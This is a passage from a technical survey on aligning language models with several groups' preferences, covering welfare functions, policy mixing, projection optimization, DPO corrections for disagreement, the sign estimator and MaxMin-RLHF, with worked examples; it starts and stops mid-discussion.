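The formula also needs accurate probabilities for responses that a group's policy rarely gives. With β = 0.1, group 1's policy gives response C less than once in 20,000 responses, but the mixture depends on that exact probability. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect policies by 2e^C·L, where L is the largest error in any log-probability and the constant C is an upper bound on KL(π_ref ‖ π_g), each policy's divergence from the reference policy. In the A/B/C example, the factor 2e^C is about 2 with β = 1 and about 100 with β = 0.1.

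Mixing policies fails without a penalty on drift. Shi and colleagues imagine two rewards and four responses, which score (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). The third response has the highest average. But without a penalty, the policy trained on the first reward always gives the first response and the policy trained on the second always gives the second, so neither policy contains information about which of the other two responses is better. A KL penalty preserves this information, because each policy then gives the third response more often than the fourth.

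Rewarded soups, an alternative that needs less compute, averages the models' parameters and runs the single resulting model. Shi and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is not always one of these averages. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, with separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding earned 12.8 percent more reward than parameter averaging when all three objectives had equal weight. It did worse than a model retrained on the combined reward when the only objectives were harmlessness and humour.

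They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. Alone, the three scored 41.7, 26.2 and 27.4 on a coding test. With nearly equal weights, the mixture scored 22.0, below all three, but with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model it scored 45.1, above all three. These scores are not the rewards that the models were trained on, so the theory doesn't imply that the mixture's score should lie between those of the individual models. A developer would still have to measure the effect of a given set of weights.

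Single-objective models can be combined without retraining. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) extends this idea to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

### The weights hidden in a non-linear rule

Now let the welfare function be concave, as every power mean with p of at most 1 is, and increasing in each group's value. The problem is to maximise

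W(V₁(π), …, V_G(π)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

1. If a policy mixes two others at random, each group's value is the corresponding average of its two values. Since W is concave and the KL divergence is strictly convex, the objective has exactly one best policy, π*.
2. Let λ_g be the slope of W at the optimum, meaning how fast welfare rises as group g's value rises from V_g(π*). (The separate letter distinguishes these slopes from the fixed weights w_g inside the welfare function.)
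3. Take a very small step from π* towards any other policy π. Welfare changes in proportion to Σ_g λ_g (V_g(π) − V_g(π*)). The weighted sum Σ_g λ_g V_g changes by the same amount.
4. No such step improves the original objective, because π* is its optimum. So no such step improves the weighted sum less the same penalty. That objective is concave too, so a policy that no small step can improve is the best one.

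It follows that π* is also the optimal policy for an ordinary reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_g λ_g r_g(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

A single combined reward therefore exists for a non-linear rule applied to expected values. Unlike the merged reward r_W of the previous section, it uses the same weights for every prompt and response. But those weights depend on the group values at the optimum, which nobody knows before solving the problem.

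For a power mean, the weights are

λ_g = w_g (W/V_g)^(1−p).

At p = 1, λ_g equals w_g. At p = 0, which is Nash welfare, it equals w_g W/V_g. With equal group weights, λ_g is then proportional to 1/V_g, so a group with half the value of another counts twice as much. As p falls further, more weight shifts to the worst-off groups. The minimum is not differentiable where several groups tie for last place, but the result still holds with suitable weights on the tied groups. For the policy from the last section that gave A and C 42 percent of the time each, those weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

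*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for agents that act over many steps and learn from a fixed dataset. It also shows why the result needs the penalty. In its example, one response is worth 1 to the first group and 4 to the second, and another is worth 3 to the first and 1 to the second. The product of the group values is highest when the policy gives the first response 58 percent of the time, which yields values of 1.83 and 2.75. The weights are the reciprocals of these values, 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights both responses score exactly 2, so every policy maximizes the weighted sum, not only the one that gives the first response 58 percent of the time.

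The egalitarian optimum in this example is a different policy. It gives the first response 40 percent of the time, and each group gets a value of 2.2, but its weights have the same ratio of 3 to 2. Without a penalty, two rules can therefore have the same supporting weights but different optimal policies, so the weights alone do not identify either policy.

A KL penalty breaks the tie. Suppose β = 0.1, the reference policy gives both responses equally often, and welfare is the logarithm of the product, so that λ_g = 1/V_g. (The logarithm ranks policies the same way as the product, but changes how welfare trades off against the penalty.) The optimal policy then gives the first response 57 percent of the time. At that policy, the combined rewards are 2.012 and 1.984, and the gap between them produces the same 57 percent.

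The result is very sensitive to small errors in the weights. If group 1's weight is 5 percent too high, the share of the first response falls from 57 to 44 percent. With β = 0.01, the same error reduces the share from 58 percent to less than 1 percent. The weighted sum has the right optimum for any positive β, but when the penalty is weak, a developer would need extremely accurate weights to find it.

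The formula is simpler if each group's value includes the penalty. Xiong and Singh do this by applying the welfare function to E[r_g] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The total penalty then scales with the sum of the weights, so only the ratios between the weights affect the policy. The optimum is always a geometric mixture of the groups' own policies, with exponents that sum to one.

With two groups, the only number to choose is group 1's share of the weight. As this share goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves from group 2's policy to group 1's, and the optimum for every power mean lies somewhere on that path. A developer could try a few dozen shares, estimate both group values for each, and pick the best under any rule. With ten groups there are nine numbers to choose, and trying all combinations is impractical.

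Developers may also not know which rule they want. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe how to build a small portfolio of policies that contains at least one close-to-optimal policy for any rule in a wide range. People could then compare a few actual policies instead of debating the value of p.

### Searching for the weights

The obvious procedure is to guess the weights, find the best policy for them, measure the group values, set each weight to 1/V_g, and repeat. In the example from Kim and colleagues, without a penalty, this procedure alternates between two responses and never settles. If the policy always gives the first response, the values are 1 and 4, so the new weights are 1 and 0.25. These favour the second response, which has values of 3 and 1. The weights then become 0.33 and 1, which favour the first response again.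 With β = 0.1, the procedure still oscillates.

A better approach treats the weights as the unknowns in their own optimisation problem. For a welfare function that adds up the logarithms of the group values, the right weights minimise

E[β log Z_λ(x)] − Σ_g log λ_g,

where the average is over prompts and Z_λ(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_g λ_g r_g(x,y)/β) over all responses. The slope of the first term with respect to λ_g is group g's value under the policy for the current weights. Setting the total slope to zero gives V_g = 1/λ_g, as required. The problem is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and it has only one unknown per group however large the language model is.

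FairDICE uses a version of this idea and learns the weights together with the policy. Kim and colleagues first tested it in a small grid world with three goals, each rewarding a different objective, using 300 recordings of an agent that moved at random. An agent trained to maximize the sum of the rewards headed for the nearest goal, while one trained to maximize Nash welfare visited all three about equally. The Nash welfare agent had a total reward of 0.082, compared with 0.086 for the other agent, but its fairness index, which is 1 when all objectives score equally, was 0.996 compared with 0.50.

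Fixing the weights at the learned values and adding random errors lowered Nash welfare, as the theory predicts. On five simulated robot tasks with two objectives each, the method matched or beat the best of 30 preset weightings of three competing methods. None of these tests used a language model, and all had known rewards with a natural zero.

Estimating a group's value from samples also biases its weight. Suppose the true value is 1 and a small sample yields an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The estimates are right on average, but the weights are their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 instead of 1, so the group gets too much weight. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this bias and corrects for it. The number of samples the corrected method needs to get within ε of the best welfare grows roughly as 1/ε², which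 is the best possible order.

Reciprocal weights also become very large when a group's value is near zero. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests weights proportional to 1/(V_g − n_g + δ), where n_g is a very poor outcome for objective g and δ is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. Choosing n_g sets the zero point from which V_g is measured. The paper describes this rule as theoretically promising but discusses it in an appendix on non-linear methods and their failures in practice.

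### Projection optimization

Xiong and Singh avoid the slopes of W. Their method, projection optimization, sets a target level of welfare c and tries to reach it. The target set contains every list of group values whose welfare is at least c. Because W is concave, this set is convex, so any point outside it has a single nearest point inside. The method then repeats five steps:

1. Take the average of the group values achieved in all rounds so far.
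2. Find the nearest point in the target set. This is the projection that gives the method its name.
3. Use the difference between that point and the current average as the weights. A group whose value has to rise further gets more weight, and no weight is negative, since raising a group's value never takes a point out of the target set.
4. Find the best policy for the weighted sum with these weights. If each group already has its own policy, this is their geometric mixture.
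5. Add the new policy's group values to the running average, in which every round counts equally.

The final policy picks one of the rounds at random and answers as that round's policy would.

For egalitarian welfare the projection is simple, because the nearest point raises every group below c to exactly c. The weights are then the groups' shortfalls. In the example with values of (1, 4) and (3, 1), and again without a penalty, let c be 2.2, the highest minimum that any policy can achieve. Starting with the first response, the method proceeds as follows:

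| Round | Response | Average values so far | Shortfalls, used as the next weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1, 4 | 1.2, 0 |
| 2 | Second | 2, 2.5 | 0.2, 0 |
| 3 | Second | 2.33, 2 | 0, 0.2 |
| 4 | First | 2, 2.5 | 0.2, 0 |
| 5 | Second | 2.2, 2.2 | 0, 0 |

Each round's policy always gives the same response, and none of them is fair by itself. But the first response was chosen in two of the five rounds, so picking a round at random gives it 40 percent of the time, which is the egalitarian optimum. Averaging is what stops the endless swings of the obvious procedure, because a single new round can change the average only a little once several rounds have passed. (Mathematically, this is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way of minimising a convex function, applied to the squared distance from the target set.)

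If c is too low, the method stops as soon as it reaches the target, although a better policy may exist. If c is too high, the method finds the policy closest to the target, which need not be the one with the highest welfare. With c = 3 in the same example, the closest policy gives the first response 46 percent of the time. Its group values are 2.08 and 2.38, so its minimum is below the achievable 2.2. To find the maximum, a developer would therefore have to try several levels of c.

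Each objective can be one group's reward, but Xiong and Singh also consider several groups that share the same objectives and weigh them differently. For example, one group might care mostly about safety and another about humour. Each group has its own welfare function over the objectives and its own target set. Xiong and Singh propose two goals for this case.

The first goal is consensus, which means finding a policy that satisfies every group. The target is the overlap of all the groups' target sets, and the five steps stay the same. If the groups demand too much, there may be no policy in the overlap. The second goal is to minimise the groups' combined shortfall. The method projects onto each group's target set separately, measures how far each group is from its target, and combines these distances using an exponent q, which determines how heavily the largest ones count. The weights for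 the next round combine the groups' directions, giving more influence to groups that are further from their targets.

The bound for consensus shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound for the combined shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2q)). This is the same rate when q = 1, but halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds when q = 2 and 64 times as many when q = 3. A larger q gives more protection to the group with the largest shortfall, but it also weakens the guarantee.

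Shapira and colleagues report that a developer can use a logistic model to learn the groups' importance weights from which objective people choose to give feedback on. This assumes that people give feedback more often on what matters more to them.

Xiong and Singh also give a reward-free variant, which learns a policy for each objective directly from comparisons, as DPO does, and mixes the policies. The fourth step then needs no rewards at all, but the first step still needs the group values. If the penalty is part of the value, a group's value under any policy π is

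(the value of the group's own best policy) − β KL(π ‖ π_g).

The second term depends only on the policies, but the first contains the group's unknown constant. The variant therefore doesn't need the reward models, but it still needs the baseline policy described earlier.

### Results on language models

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama-2-7B with three off-the-shelf reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They started from a separate policy for each objective and ran seven rounds of reweighting, with values from the reward models. They call this version nearly training-free because it only mixes the outputs of the initial policies once those are trained. They compared it with existing methods under a power mean with p = 0.5 and under the minimum.

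The projection method did best in most comparisons, with several exceptions. On harmlessness and humour, max-min RLHF, which directly trains a policy to maximise the lowest reward, reached a higher minimum. It also did best in three of the comparisons with several groups, and multi-objective decoding with fixed weights did best in one of the other comparisons.

Shi and colleagues also found that mixing fell short of retraining on this same pair, harmlessness and humour. This suggests that the mixing step sometimes limits the result, since token-by-token decoding only approximates the mixture and better weights cannot correct that error. In those cases, another round of training might be worthwhile.

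The "groups" in these experiments are different weightings of the same objectives. No group of people supplied its own comparisons, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles noisy rewards learned from a small group, or disagreement within a group. They also don't show how well the reward-free version works on a language model, because the tested version uses reward models. The harmlessness and humour scores come from separate models with no common zero or unit, so taking the minimum of the two is somewhat arbitrary.

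### Choosing new weights while the model writes

Projection optimization sets its weights before anyone uses the model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead compute new weights several times within each response. Their method aims for egalitarian welfare and starts from a single reference model. For each objective, they train a value function that reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward of the finished one.

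To continue a response, the reference model generates 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, and the value functions score every block on every objective. The program then searches for the weights that minimize the best achievable weighted value, less the KL penalty. This is the convex problem above, without the logarithms of the weights and with the weights summing to one. The program keeps the block with the highest weighted score and continues the response from there.

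The search is based on a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent chooses the weights that give it the lowest weighted sum. Because the opponent always shifts weight towards objectives with low scores, the solution tends to equalise the scores. Son and colleagues found that a weak penalty concentrates the weight on the worst objective, while a strong one keeps the weights nearly equal.

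The method was tested on Gemma-2-2B with prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored each response on both qualities, and a response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the two scores for the reference model's response.

| Method | Win rate on the lower score | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for each block | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Model trained to imitate the method above | 57.9% | 0.32 |
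| Equal weights for each block | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on the equally weighted reward | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO on preferences from the equally weighted reward | 52.8% | 0.32 |

Choosing new weights improved the win rate by only 1.5 percentage points over equal weights and added less than 5 percent to the running time. Most of the gain over the trained models came from generating and scoring many blocks, which takes about ten times as long as ordinary generation. Imitation kept much of the gain at ordinary speed. When the researchers measured results with the reward models instead of GPT-4o, block-by-block decoding with equal weights had a higher worst-case reward than multi-objective decoding or parameter averaging did with any fixed weighting they tried.

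At each point in a response, the method protects the objective that is doing worst, so it cannot trade a loss on one prompt for a gain on another, as projection optimization can. This is probably an advantage for a safety objective, which should hold in every answer, but a drawback for groups that care about different prompts. In a test with up to ten objectives, such as autonomy and compassion, the method consistently outperformed equal weights, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell as the number of objectives grew.

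*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also steers a fixed model token by token, using a game in which the objectives compete for influence. However, the user sets the weights, and the method does not use a welfare function.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) avoids separate training. It prompts Llama 3.1 8B with a question and one person's opinion, and treats the prompted model as that person's policy. It then searches for a statement that does well under egalitarian welfare, judging each statement by the person whose policy gives it the lowest probability. Because this measure ignores the reference policy, it differs from the induced reward. A bland, fluent sentence can have a high probability under every policy even if no one particularly agrees with it.

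## When DPO can learn the groups' average

Of the welfare functions considered so far, the average requires the least information from the data. It needs only a common unit, because the groups' unknown constants cannot change it. A developer with a separate DPO policy for each group can optimize the average by mixing those policies, but then has to keep every model and run them together. Training a single policy directly on the comparisons would be simpler, but whether it works depends on what the developer knows about the people who made them.

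### Where DPO's derivation breaks

Fix a prompt and two responses, and write Δ_g = r_g(x,y₁) − r_g(x,y₂) for group g's reward gap. The average gap is Δ̄ = Σ_g w_g Δ_g. The policy that maximises the average reward, less the KL penalty, has the usual form, with the average reward in the exponent. Its induced rewards therefore satisfy

h(π*) = Δ̄, where h(π) = β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

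This half of DPO's derivation still holds when groups disagree, but Shirali and colleagues point out that the other half does not. DPO has to express the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the policy, and that probability is Σ_g w_g σ(Δ_g), which depends on every group's gap and not only on the average gap.

With two equally sized groups, gaps of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 4 and −2 all average 1, but y₁ wins 73, 69 and 55 percent of the pooled comparisons respectively. DPO uses σ(Δ̄) in place of the average of the groups' sigmoids, and the two are equal only in the first case. In the other two cases, DPO underestimates the average gap because the groups disagree.

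### Two comparisons from the same person

In general, no method can recover the groups' average from anonymous comparisons alone, so recovering it requires more data or an extra assumption. The smallest addition Shirali and colleagues consider is to record which comparisons came from the same person, without recording that person's identity or group.

They start by expanding the sigmoid around the average gap:

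Σ_g w_g σ(Δ_g) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V, where V = Σ_g w_g (Δ_g − Δ̄)².

The term in σ′ is missing because the groups' deviations from the average cancel out. Ordinary DPO keeps only σ(Δ̄). *First-order corrected DPO* also keeps the variance term, replaces Δ̄ with h(π), and minimises the average of

−log[σ(h(π)) + (α/2) σ″(h(π)) V]

over the recorded comparisons, where y₁ is now the preferred response. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the expansion itself corresponds to α = 1.

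The loss requires V for each pair of responses, and the linked comparisons provide it. The chance that a member of group g chooses y₁ is p_g = σ(Δ_g).

1. Collect comparisons in twos, with the same person making both. They can concern different prompts.
2. Train a model J to predict the chance that a person picks the first-listed response in both comparisons.
3. Enter the same comparison into J twice. The output J₁ estimates Σ_g w_g p_g².
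4. Enter the comparison once as it stands and once with the responses swapped. The output J₂ estimates Σ_g w_g p_g(1 − p_g).
5. The sum J₁ + J₂ is the average of p_g, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is its variance across groups.
6. Divide by σ′(Δ̄)², again with h(π) in place of Δ̄, to turn the variance of the probabilities into an approximate variance of the reward gaps.

In the earlier example of two equal groups with gaps of 4 and −1, y₁ wins 63 percent of single comparisons. If everyone had a 63 percent chance of choosing y₁, a person would choose it twice in a row 39 percent of the time. With the two groups, this happens 52 percent of the time, because someone who chose y₁ once probably belongs to the first group. An observer can detect the disagreement from this higher rate.

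The method assumes that a person's answers are independent once their group is known. It also relies on J to extrapolate, since few annotators judge the same pair twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the prior question of when pairwise data can show whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or non-binary answers that a forced choice hides.

When the average gap is positive, σ″ is negative, so the correction pulls the predicted win rate towards 50 percent. The policy must then have a larger gap to match the same data. The next table shows the gap each loss would fit with unlimited data on one pair of responses, if V were known exactly and α = 1.

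| Gaps of the two groups | Average gap | Fitted by DPO | Fitted with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 4 and −1 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.98 |

The correction is nearly exact when the groups disagree moderately. When they disagree strongly, it overshoots but still halves the error. In extreme cases the corrected "probability" can be negative, so the loss needs a small positive floor inside the logarithm.

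With only two responses and a known variance below 4, the corrected probability exceeds one half exactly when the gap is positive, so the fitted gap always favours the response that wins the pooled comparisons. The correction therefore cannot fix the case where a small group feels so strongly that the average favours the other response. It changes the size of the gap but not its sign, because the variance measures how far apart the groups are, not whether the extreme opinions lie mostly on one side.

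*MixDPO* (2026) treats preference strength as a random variable and learns its distribution during training. On three preference datasets, it preserved subgroup preferences better than standard methods while remaining competitive overall. If the comparisons are anonymous, though, the impossibility result implies that any estimate of the average depends on the assumed form of that distribution.

### One label from every group

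At the other extreme, suppose one member of each group labels every pair, and all groups count equally. Shirali and colleagues show that a simple change to DPO then recovers the right policy, if it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree.

The proof takes a few lines. The chance that every group chooses y₁ is the product of the σ(Δ_g), and the chance that every group chooses y₂ is the product of the σ(−Δ_g). Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, the ratio of the first product to the second is exp(Σ_g Δ_g). Among unanimous pairs, the probability that the choice was y₁ is therefore

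σ(Σ_g Δ_g) = σ(G Δ̄).

The average gap is now the only unknown, and h(π) can replace it as in the original derivation. The loss is −log σ(G h(π)) when everyone prefers y₁, −log σ(−G h(π)) when everyone prefers y₂, and zero when the vote is split. With one group, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

If the gaps are 4 and −1, both groups choose y₁ in 26.4 percent of cases and both choose y₂ in 1.3 percent. The odds are about 20 to 1, or e³, where 3 is the sum of the two gaps. Half of that sum is the average gap, 1.5. A developer who wants one group to count double can collect two independent labels from it, because its gap then appears twice in the sum.

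The drawback is that pairs with a split vote are discarded. If every group chooses y₁ with probability p, the share of such pairs is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The last row is for groups in two opposed camps of equal size.

| Chance of choosing y₁ | 2 groups | 4 groups | 6 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in every group | 18% | 34% | 47% | 65% |
| 70% in every group | 42% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
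| 50% in every group | 50% | 87.5% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 90% in half the groups, 10% in the rest | 82% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

In the bottom-right case, a developer would need about 850,000 labels for each usable pair. The loss is least efficient when groups conflict, and that is when a developer needs it most.

These shares somewhat overstate the waste when there are few groups, because a unanimous pair gives information about the sum of all the gaps. If everyone is indifferent, training with the loss takes 2^(G−1)/G times as many labelled pairs as estimating each group's gap separately and averaging. This factor is 1 for two groups, 2 for four and 51 for ten.

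### Why split votes cannot help

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, a loss cannot both use the split votes and lead to the optimal policy for every set of Bradley–Terry rewards. Their theorem covers losses that add up one term per pair, where each term depends on the groups' votes and on the probabilities that π and π_ref give the two responses. If such a loss always leads to the optimal policy, its terms for split votes cannot depend on the policy, so they have no effect on training.

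Their proof is about groups that are almost certain of their choices, so that only a few voting patterns remain possible. A shorter argument, which also covers two and three groups, uses a step from their proof showing that the loss can depend on the policy only through h.

1. Take two groups that choose y₁ over y₂ with odds a and b. The average gap is Δ̄ = ½ log(ab).
2. Let s₁₀ be the slope of the loss with respect to h when only the first group chooses y₁, and define s₀₁, s₁₁ and s₀₀ in the same way.
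3. For the loss to have its minimum at h = Δ̄, the expected slope there must be zero. Apart from a common factor, this means s₀₀ + s₁₀a + s₀₁b + s₁₁ab = 0.
4. Now vary a and b while keeping their product fixed at K. The average gap stays the same, so the four slopes do too. The condition becomes s₀₀ + s₁₁K + s₁₀a + s₀₁K/a = 0 for every positive a.
5. A sum of a constant, a multiple of a and a multiple of 1/a can be zero for every a only if both multiples are zero. So s₁₀ = s₀₁ = 0.

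With more groups, each split pattern contributes its own product of odds, and no two of these products cancel for all odds. Only the two unanimous patterns depend on the odds through the average gap alone. The frequency of a split vote also depends on how the groups differ, which the loss cannot account for.

The theorem therefore does not cover losses that receive extra information about each pair, such as first-order corrected DPO, which uses an estimate of V. It also does not cover methods that are right only for some populations, and it applies only to a single policy trained in one run.

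Shirali and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants both consistency and efficiency has to give up direct optimisation. They suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the rewards, relabelling a preference dataset with the average, and running DPO on the result. This uses every comparison and avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer must train and store one more model per group. (The new labels need to be random, with y₁ preferred with probability σ(Δ̄). Always preferring the response with the higher average would lose the size of the gaps.)

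The conclusion about reward models is slightly too strong. DPO policies trained separately for each group also use every comparison, and mixing them gives the same optimum. Efficiency seems to require a separate model for each group, but not necessarily a reward model.

### Tests with simulated groups

Shirali and colleagues first tested both losses in a small artificial setting, where prompts and responses are numbers from 1 to 40 arranged in a circle. One of three equal-sized groups wants a response equal to the prompt, and the other two want responses 10 steps away, one on each side. Each group's reward falls linearly with distance from the response it wants until it reaches zero, and the best policy for the groups' average reward favours the two outer positions.

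Ordinary DPO instead favoured responses close to the prompt, as the Borda count does. With α = 1, the corrected loss favoured the outer positions, and larger values brought it closer to the optimum. The derivation doesn't justify values above 1, so in practice α has to be tuned. The agreement-only loss largely recovered the optimal policy.

They also tried the agreement-only loss in the Llama-3-8B experiment described earlier, which had three simulated groups, 160,800 training pairs and 17,104 test pairs. The table shows the share of test pairs that each model ranked in the same order as the average reward, over five training runs.

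| | Pooled labels | Agreement-only loss | Gain in each run, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 |
| DPO policy | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 |

The gain was positive in all ten comparisons, but the experiment leaves out the method's main drawback, which is that a developer with one vote per group would have to discard every pair on which the votes split. The researchers instead resampled the three groups' votes on each pair until they agreed and used that choice as the label, so both methods had a label for every pair. The agreed labels also contain less random noise than a single person's choice, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers did not test first-order corrected DPO on a language model.

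### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues leave the data anonymous and instead assume that people's deviations from the average reward are symmetric, so a deviation of a given size is as common above the average as below it. Normally distributed preferences, which economists often assume, meet this condition.

Under symmetry, the response that wins most pooled comparisons also has the higher average reward. If the average gap is zero, each person with a gap of t has a counterpart with a gap of −t, and since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the pooled rate is 50 percent. Raising the average gap while keeping the deviations fixed raises everyone's chance of choosing y₁, so the rate goes above 50 percent.

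The pooled rate thus reveals the sign of the average gap, though not its size. The sign estimator uses only the sign. In place of the usual logarithmic loss, it minimises

−z · sign(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where z is 1 if the person chose y₁ and −1 otherwise. This amounts to counting the choices that the reward orders wrongly. The sign function has no useful slope for training, so the researchers replace it with a smooth curve, 2σ(λt) − 1, and make it steeper as training proceeds.

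Any two groups of equal size are symmetric around their average, so the sign estimator works in the earlier example, where the groups rate three responses (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The average ranks y₂ above y₁ above y₃, and the pooled majorities agree with this order in all three pairs. The sign estimator recovers it as long as every pair appears in the data, whereas the Borda winner changed with the sampling.

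Ordinary reward learning can fail even under symmetry. In a counterexample from Aouad and colleagues, rewards are weighted sums of two features, and two equal groups have the weights (2, −1) and (0, 1), which average to (1, 0). Pooled training gives more influence to the second group, whose choices are less certain. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the estimated weights are about 13 degrees off in direction, however much data is used.

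When rewards are linear in known features, the method is guaranteed to recover the direction of the average weights, which determines the ranking, but not their length. Its error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Earlier methods of similar generality have rates closer to n^(−1/d) for d features, which is too slow to be practical for a language model with thousands of features.

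For linear rewards, the missing length does little harm because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β. But in general, a ranking identifies the best response without determining how often a policy with a KL penalty should give the others. This also makes the sign loss awkward to use in DPO itself, where the reward gaps determine the policy and no later step can set their scale.

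Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", built from real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. They had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a linear reward to each twin and treated the average of these rewards as the truth.

| | Ordinary reward learning | Sign estimator |
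|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs ordered wrongly | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Pairs ordered wrongly, with 12 times the variance between people | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that used each user's identity to sort people into two, three or five clusters. The experiment did not impose symmetry, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. But an angle of 42 degrees is still a large error, and the twins did not disagree much, as two chosen at random differed on average by 10 percentage points in their chance of preferring an answer.

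This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns methods that must work for every population. Assuming symmetry excludes the lopsided population used in its proof. The sign estimator still fails when symmetry is far from holding. It would choose the offensive response in the earlier example of an offended minority and the medium-length summary in the summary-length example, because both win the pooled comparisons despite their low averages.

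Aouad and colleagues themselves criticise ordinary reward learning with an example of this kind, in which 70 percent of people slightly prefer an option that the other 30 percent strongly dislike. But the sign estimator would also favour that option, because it wins more than half of the comparisons.

### Measuring strength by response time

A strongly opposed minority would show up if the data recorded how much people care. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and decides when the total reaches b or −b. The evidence drifts at a rate v, equal to the person's utility gap between the options, so stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. Ignoring the times reduces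 the model to Bradley–Terry, with choice probability σ(2bv).

The researchers derive a weight w_b(t) for a choice that took time t. The weight is large for quick decisions and close to zero for very slow ones. If the developer counts each choice as 1 or −1 and multiplies it by its weight, the expected result for a person with gap v is exactly v. Because the expected result is linear in v, averaging over many people gives the average gap for any distribution of preferences, even if each person makes only one choice and remains anonymous. The developer can also estimate b from the same data.

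In simulations and on a dataset of choices between sooner and later payments, the method did as well as one that knew b in advance. When the method based on choices alone was given more data, its error eventually stopped falling. Echenique and colleagues have not tested the method that uses response times on comparisons of chatbot responses, and standard preference datasets do not include response times. Reading two long answers may also take much longer than deciding between them, so developers would have to separate reading time from decision time. The method also assumes that everyone has the same b, which is another way of assuming a common unit. A group that usually takes longer to decide would therefore appear to have weaker preferences than it does.

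## Protecting the worst-off group by reward, loss or regret

A policy that is best on average can still serve one group badly. Three methods instead train a shared policy for whichever group is worst off, but each defines "worst off" differently. MaxMin-RLHF uses the lowest expected reward, Group Robust Preference Optimization uses the highest DPO loss, and min-max regret aggregation uses the largest regret. A group's regret is the reward it loses under the shared policy compared with a policy trained for it alone.

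### A case where the measures disagree

Suppose there are only two responses, and the groups' rewards have a common zero and unit.

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 5 |

If the policy gives A with probability t, the value is 3t for group 1 and 5 − t for group 2. Group 1 has the lower value for every t, so maximising the lowest value means always giving A (ignoring the KL penalty). The regrets are 3(1 − t) for group 1 and t for group 2. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at t = 0.75.

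The loss takes a little more work. Let the reference policy give both responses equally often, so that the policy's induced reward gap is h = β log(t/(1 − t)). If group g chooses A over C with probability p_g, its average DPO loss is

L_g = log(1 + e^(−h)) + (1 − p_g)h.

Here p₁ is 95 percent and p₂ is 27 percent. The first term is the same for both groups, so group 2 has the higher loss when h is positive, and group 1 does when h is negative. Because the groups have opposite favourites, moving h away from zero in either direction raises the higher loss. The best policy by this measure therefore has h = 0 and chooses either option with equal probability.

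| Policy | Group values | Regrets | Losses with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (best lowest value) | 3 and 4 | 0 and 1 | Unbounded |
| A 75% of the time (best largest regret) | 2.25 and 4.25 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.34 and 1.09 |
| A 50% of the time (best highest loss) | 1.5 and 4.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 and 0.69 |

Subtracting 4 from both of group 2's rewards wouldn't change any comparison, but the policy with the highest minimum value would then give A only 25 percent of the time. The other two policies would stay the same. The loss doesn't need a common unit either, because it depends only on the comparisons and the policy. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect the strength of a group's preference, so the coin flip remains the answer however strongly group 1 prefers A.

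The three measures agree when the groups' preferences mirror each other, as they do over A and C in the original A/B/C example, where all three measures choose the coin flip.

### Lowest reward: MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for the policy that maximises

min_g V_g(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is egalitarian welfare applied to expected values. They motivate it with an impossibility result for a single pooled reward. Suppose each group's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with coefficients θ_g, and no feature vector is longer than D. If θ is the pooled fit with unlimited data, then

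‖θ − θ_g‖ ≥ ε(1 − w_g)/(4D),

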